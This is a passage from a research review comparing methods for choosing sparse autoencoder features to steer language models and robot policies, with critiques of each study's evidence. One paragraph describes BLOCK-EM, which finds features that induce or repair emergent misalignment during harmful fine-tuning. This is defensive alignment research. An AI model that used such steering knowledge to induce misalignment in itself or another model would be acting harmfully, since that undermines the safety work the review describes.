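Removing features with low output scores increased the average number of intended tokens in the steered text from about 0.5 to more than 1.1, while removing the same number at random made no clear difference. This test favours the output score, because both count tokens from the same list. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades steered text from 0 to 2. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores originally published with AxBench. The improvement over their own unfiltered features was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter.

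Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether features that people can understand are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well a language model could predict when each SAE's features would activate, and how well the features steered. The rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.165, with an interval that includes zero, so part of the overall link may come from sparsity. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the most interpretable features within one SAE steer best.

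To find better features for steering, they amplify each feature and measure the change in token confidence, which they compute from the k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

Wang and colleagues select the features with the largest change in C in either direction. They interpret a lower C as greater confidence, but a more confident prediction can have a higher C. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 give a C of 1.04, while 0.9 and 0.05 give 1.55. This doesn't affect the selection, which ignores the sign of the change. They report that this method improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent over selection by output score. Among the selected features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

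These results don't show that either score beats correlation with a behaviour, because each was compared only with unfiltered features, random filtering or the other score. A change in token confidence shows that a feature affects the output, but not that it affects refusals or lies, and a feature that disrupts the model could score high. The output score suits concepts that a few tokens can express, such as hair, but it may miss a feature for lying, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

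Researchers can screen features by correlation first and then by intervention. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which uses geometry to predict how easily a feature can steer a model, first ranks features by how much more often they activate on task prompts than on neutral ones. It keeps the top 300, then discards those that barely change the output when amplified. In layer 20 of a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7 per cent of the remaining features needed more than the highest steering strength tested, compared with 46 per cent in layer 36. Passing both screens therefore did not guarantee that a feature could steer the model. Any geometric rule learned from these features is untested on features outside the top 300.

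*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a more demanding causal test on features for emergent misalignment. It selects features that induce misalignment when steered in one direction and repair it when steered in the other. During fine-tuning on harmful data, it then penalises the model for moving these features in the harmful direction from their original level. Across six kinds of training data, this blocking reduced misalignment by 93 per cent, while incoherent responses rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by 4.1 per cent. The reduction is strong evidence that these features matter. But it was measured against fine-tuning without blocking, so it does not show how much better these features were than others the researchers could have blocked.

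### Mutual information and low-ranked features

Researchers have used mutual information mainly to study knowledge conflicts, in which a document given to the model contradicts what it learned in training. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) introduced SPARE, a method that selects the features whose activations share the most information with the model's choice between the document and its memory. Mutual information has no sign, so SPARE needs a further step to determine which choice each feature is associated with. It then steers the model using all the selected features together.

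Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tested features from such a list one at a time. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, some single features made the model follow the document more often than the whole set did. In layer 30, the most useful feature ranked fairly low, below several weak ones. The comparison somewhat favors single features, because the best of many features tested on the same 200 questions will have done well partly by luck.

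Their refinement uses interventions to shorten the list. They amplify each feature in turn and record the five features whose activation rises most in each affected layer. Features that many others activate are the "key" features. The method then finds the layer where steering with key features works best, and steers with them there and in earlier layers. For Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features in total, whereas SPARE can use more than 50 in a single layer. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement in accuracy of 18 per cent over the best method that steers with a large set. The refinement still starts from the correlational list, so it can't recover a feature that the list excluded.

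Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four statistical scores for choosing features: the difference in mean activation, the difference in how often a feature activates, a combination of the two, and mutual information. They tested two models on knowledge conflicts, sentiment and detoxification. In both models, steering with the features chosen by each score worked better than no steering on every task. No score was consistently best. For sentiment, mutual information had the highest success rate in Llama-2-7B (65.6 per cent, compared with 45.1 for the worst score) but the lowest in Gemma-2-2B (44.4 per cent, compared with 50.0 for the best).

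They also tested how much the exact ranking matters by keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Over 32 draws, some of the resulting sets of 100 worked better than the original top 100. This would happen even if the ranking were uninformative only beyond the first 50, so it is not evidence against the ranking of the top 50.

One reason features rank low is that an SAE may split one concept into several features, some of which score poorly. Liu and colleagues therefore add features whose directions are similar to those of top-ranked ones. This raised the average success rate by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points in all 24 combinations of score, task and model. But if a top-ranked feature tracks a confound, similar features may track it too.

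### Screening out format artefacts before intervening

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, added a check for confounds between the ranking and the intervention. They looked for SAE features related to wrong answers in Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice datasets. They presented each question in three templates and several answer orders, which let them measure four kinds of artefact for every feature:

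- **Answer letter:** how much of the feature's variation the correct letter explains, within versions of the same question in the same template.
- **Template:** how much the template explains, within versions of the same question with the same answer order.
- **Answer order:** how much the activation varies when only the order of the answers changes.
- **Text:** the feature's strongest association with properties such as topic and length.

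The first two subtract group means before looking for an association, as in the within-condition designs described earlier. The researchers converted the measurements for each kind of artefact to percentiles among all features tested in the same setting. A feature's artefact risk is its highest percentile, and they rejected any feature whose risk exceeded 0.80 in any setting.

They started with 81,304 features that had helped to predict errors, confidence or uncertainty. Only 2,205 passed the artefact limit and further requirements, such as a consistent relation to the outcome in at least two datasets. They kept the 300 with the strongest evidence. They then estimated how directly each feature pushes the model towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one:

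contribution = z · d · (u_correct − u_wrong)

z is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and each u is the output direction for a letter. Fifty-five features remained for the main interventions.

A percentile limit always rejects some features, even if none has a serious artefact. If the four percentiles were independent, only 41 per cent of features (0.8⁴) would pass in a single setting, and fewer would pass in several. The low pass rate therefore does not measure how many features are contaminated.

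The researchers edited one feature at a time by setting it to zero, setting it to its mean, or amplifying it by one of three amounts. They measured the change in the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its highest score for a wrong one. For comparison, they edited random features that were active on the test questions. They also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding hallucination features, and applied it only to the final token of the prompt.

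| Edited tokens | Features | Edits | Mean size of change in margin | Answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or options | Selected | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Question or options | Random | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Final token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Final token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| Final token | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

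On question and option tokens, the selected features moved the margin more than random ones and corrected a larger share of wrong answers (0.19 versus 0.06 per cent). But they also turned about as many correct answers into wrong ones. The 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-prompt combinations, because each combination received five edits. After the researchers adjusted for edit size and other differences, the overall advantage in margin was no longer statistically clear, although it remained for option tokens. On the final token, random features had the larger effect.

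The direction of the effects also varied with the template and answer order. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the selected features affect how strongly the model favors one answer over another in particular contexts, but that these features do not explain why the model makes errors.

The features from HalluSAE moved the margin far more but did not correct answers at a detectably higher rate. About 95.5 per cent of them exceeded the artefact limit in every setting where the method had selected them, well above the 59 per cent expected if the percentiles were independent. However, HalluSAE's features were also active far more often, with a median frequency of 58 per cent compared with 0.13 per cent for the selected features. A rarely active feature can't explain much variation in anything, so the artefact limit probably favours rare features.

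The audit also does not show whether the artefact screen itself helps. To test this, the researchers could have intervened on the 55 features that the same procedure would have selected without the screen. A comparison with HalluSAE cannot replace this test, because HalluSAE ranks features differently and tends to select ones that are active much more often.

### Ranking features in robot policies

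Screening matters more when each causal test takes a lot of work. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, studied networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Their tests were closed-loop, meaning each movement changed what the robot saw next, so every test required complete attempts at a task. For one group of ten simulated tasks, testing five features took 250 attempts. Testing all of the roughly 2,600 active features in the layer they chose in one network, OpenVLA, would have taken about 130,000 attempts.

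They compared four ways of choosing features. The event-aligned ranking looks for features whose activation changes when something happens, such as a grasp or a release. The researchers located these events from the movement of the robot's arm, without using the SAE. For an event at time t, a feature's score is

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ))

where δ runs from −5 to 5 steps and q is a template for a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. Each template sums to zero, so a constant activation scores nothing. The score therefore measures association with the event within its own time window, much like a within-condition correlation. The window-mean ranking uses a feature's average activation near events, and the task-mean ranking uses its average over the whole task. The random baseline draws from active features that none of the other rankings selected.

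The table shows how often the robot completed its task after the researchers set a single feature to zero, averaged over the top three or five features. The other network, π0.5, has one part that processes images and language and another that produces actions.

| Network and layer | No edit | Event-aligned | Window mean | Task mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
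| π0.5, image and language, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5, action, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, zeroing the event-aligned features had by far the largest effect. The size of the edit is unlikely to explain this, because the two rankings by mean activation favour the most active features, and zeroing those removes more. Here, association with an event was a better guide to a feature's effect than activity, although three of the five event-aligned features accounted for nearly all of the drop.

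The results for π0.5 do not favour any of the three scores. Zeroing single features in the image and language part had little effect, whichever score was used to select them. In the action part, all three scores identified features whose removal stopped the robot from completing most or all of its tasks. Zeroing random features did much less damage, but they were probably less active, so zeroing them was a smaller edit.

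To control for the size of the edit, Jin and colleagues also weakened selected features by 40 per cent and compared this with moving the activations equally far along directions that did not come from an SAE. In layer 17 of the action part, success fell from 99 per cent to 77 for the SAE features, 79.5 for principal components and 89 for random directions. Editing the selected features was more disruptive than editing along random directions, but barely more than editing along principal components. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a detectable effect.

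A large drop in success after suppressing a feature doesn't show that the feature is specific to the event used to select it. The researchers chose features from events in one task and suppressed them in another. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. The features may contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

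### Causal features that a screen misses

A robot can change how it performs a task without changing how often it succeeds, so Jin and colleagues also measured how high it lifted a bowl. They tested three ranked and three random features on each of two tasks. On one task, amplifying a random feature by half raised the lift by 6.1 cm, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 attempts. On the other, a ranked feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm. The random feature had a clear causal effect, but it was not among the top-ranked features on any of the three scores.

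A causally relevant feature can rank low because its activation varies too little across responses to correlate with the behaviour. A confound may also hide its correlation with the outcome, or raise the correlations of enough irrelevant features to fill the shortlist. The feature may also affect an aspect of the behaviour that the outcome score doesn't measure. Even if it reaches the shortlist, testing features one at a time may miss its effect if it works only in combination with others.

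Testing a random sample of the remaining features gives a better estimate of how many relevant ones the screen missed than testing more of the top-ranked features, which gives only limited information about those far below them. Suppose a researcher steers with the top 100 of 16,384 features and finds 20 that change the behaviour, then tests 200 of the other 16,284 at random and finds one more. At that rate, about 81 of the 16,284 would change the behaviour, so the screen probably found only about a fifth of the relevant features. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single success. But even if none of the 200 had an effect, the 95 per cent upper limit on the number of relevant features missed would be roughly 240, or about 1.5 per cent of those not in the top 100.

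The table compares the procedures by the data they need, the confounds they can leave in and the causal evidence they provide.

| Procedure | Data needed | Confounds left in | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone (CorrSteer without the test) | Scored responses | Format, subject and anything else that differs between successes and failures | Effect of steering with the whole set |
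| Correlation, then a test of each feature | Scored responses and validation questions | Irrelevant reasons for success, such as a valid answer format | Each feature raises success when amplified |
| Mutual information (SPARE) | Scored responses | The same as for correlation alone | Effect of steering with the whole set |
| Key Path Identification | Scored responses and a small set for trial steering | Confounds in the initial list | Effects of single features on other features and on answers |
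| Output score | One neutral prompt, no labels | Features that promote the right words without affecting the behaviour | One strong edit makes the expected tokens more likely |
| Token confidence | Unlabelled prompts | General disruption of the model | One edit changes the next-token probabilities |
| Activation frequency, then an output filter | Task prompts and neutral prompts | Differences in topic and wording between the prompts | Effects at a range of steering strengths |
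| Induce-and-repair steering (BLOCK-EM) | A model before and after harmful fine-tuning | Side effects on coherence and on the fine-tuning task | Steering in both directions, and blocking during training |
| Artefact screen, then direct contribution to the answer | Questions in several templates and answer orders | Artefacts that nobody measured | Larger changes in margin than random features on question and option tokens, but no net gain in correct answers |
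| Event-aligned ranking | Recorded robot attempts with arm positions | Movements that many tasks share | Lower task success after zeroing, with similar drops on other tasks |
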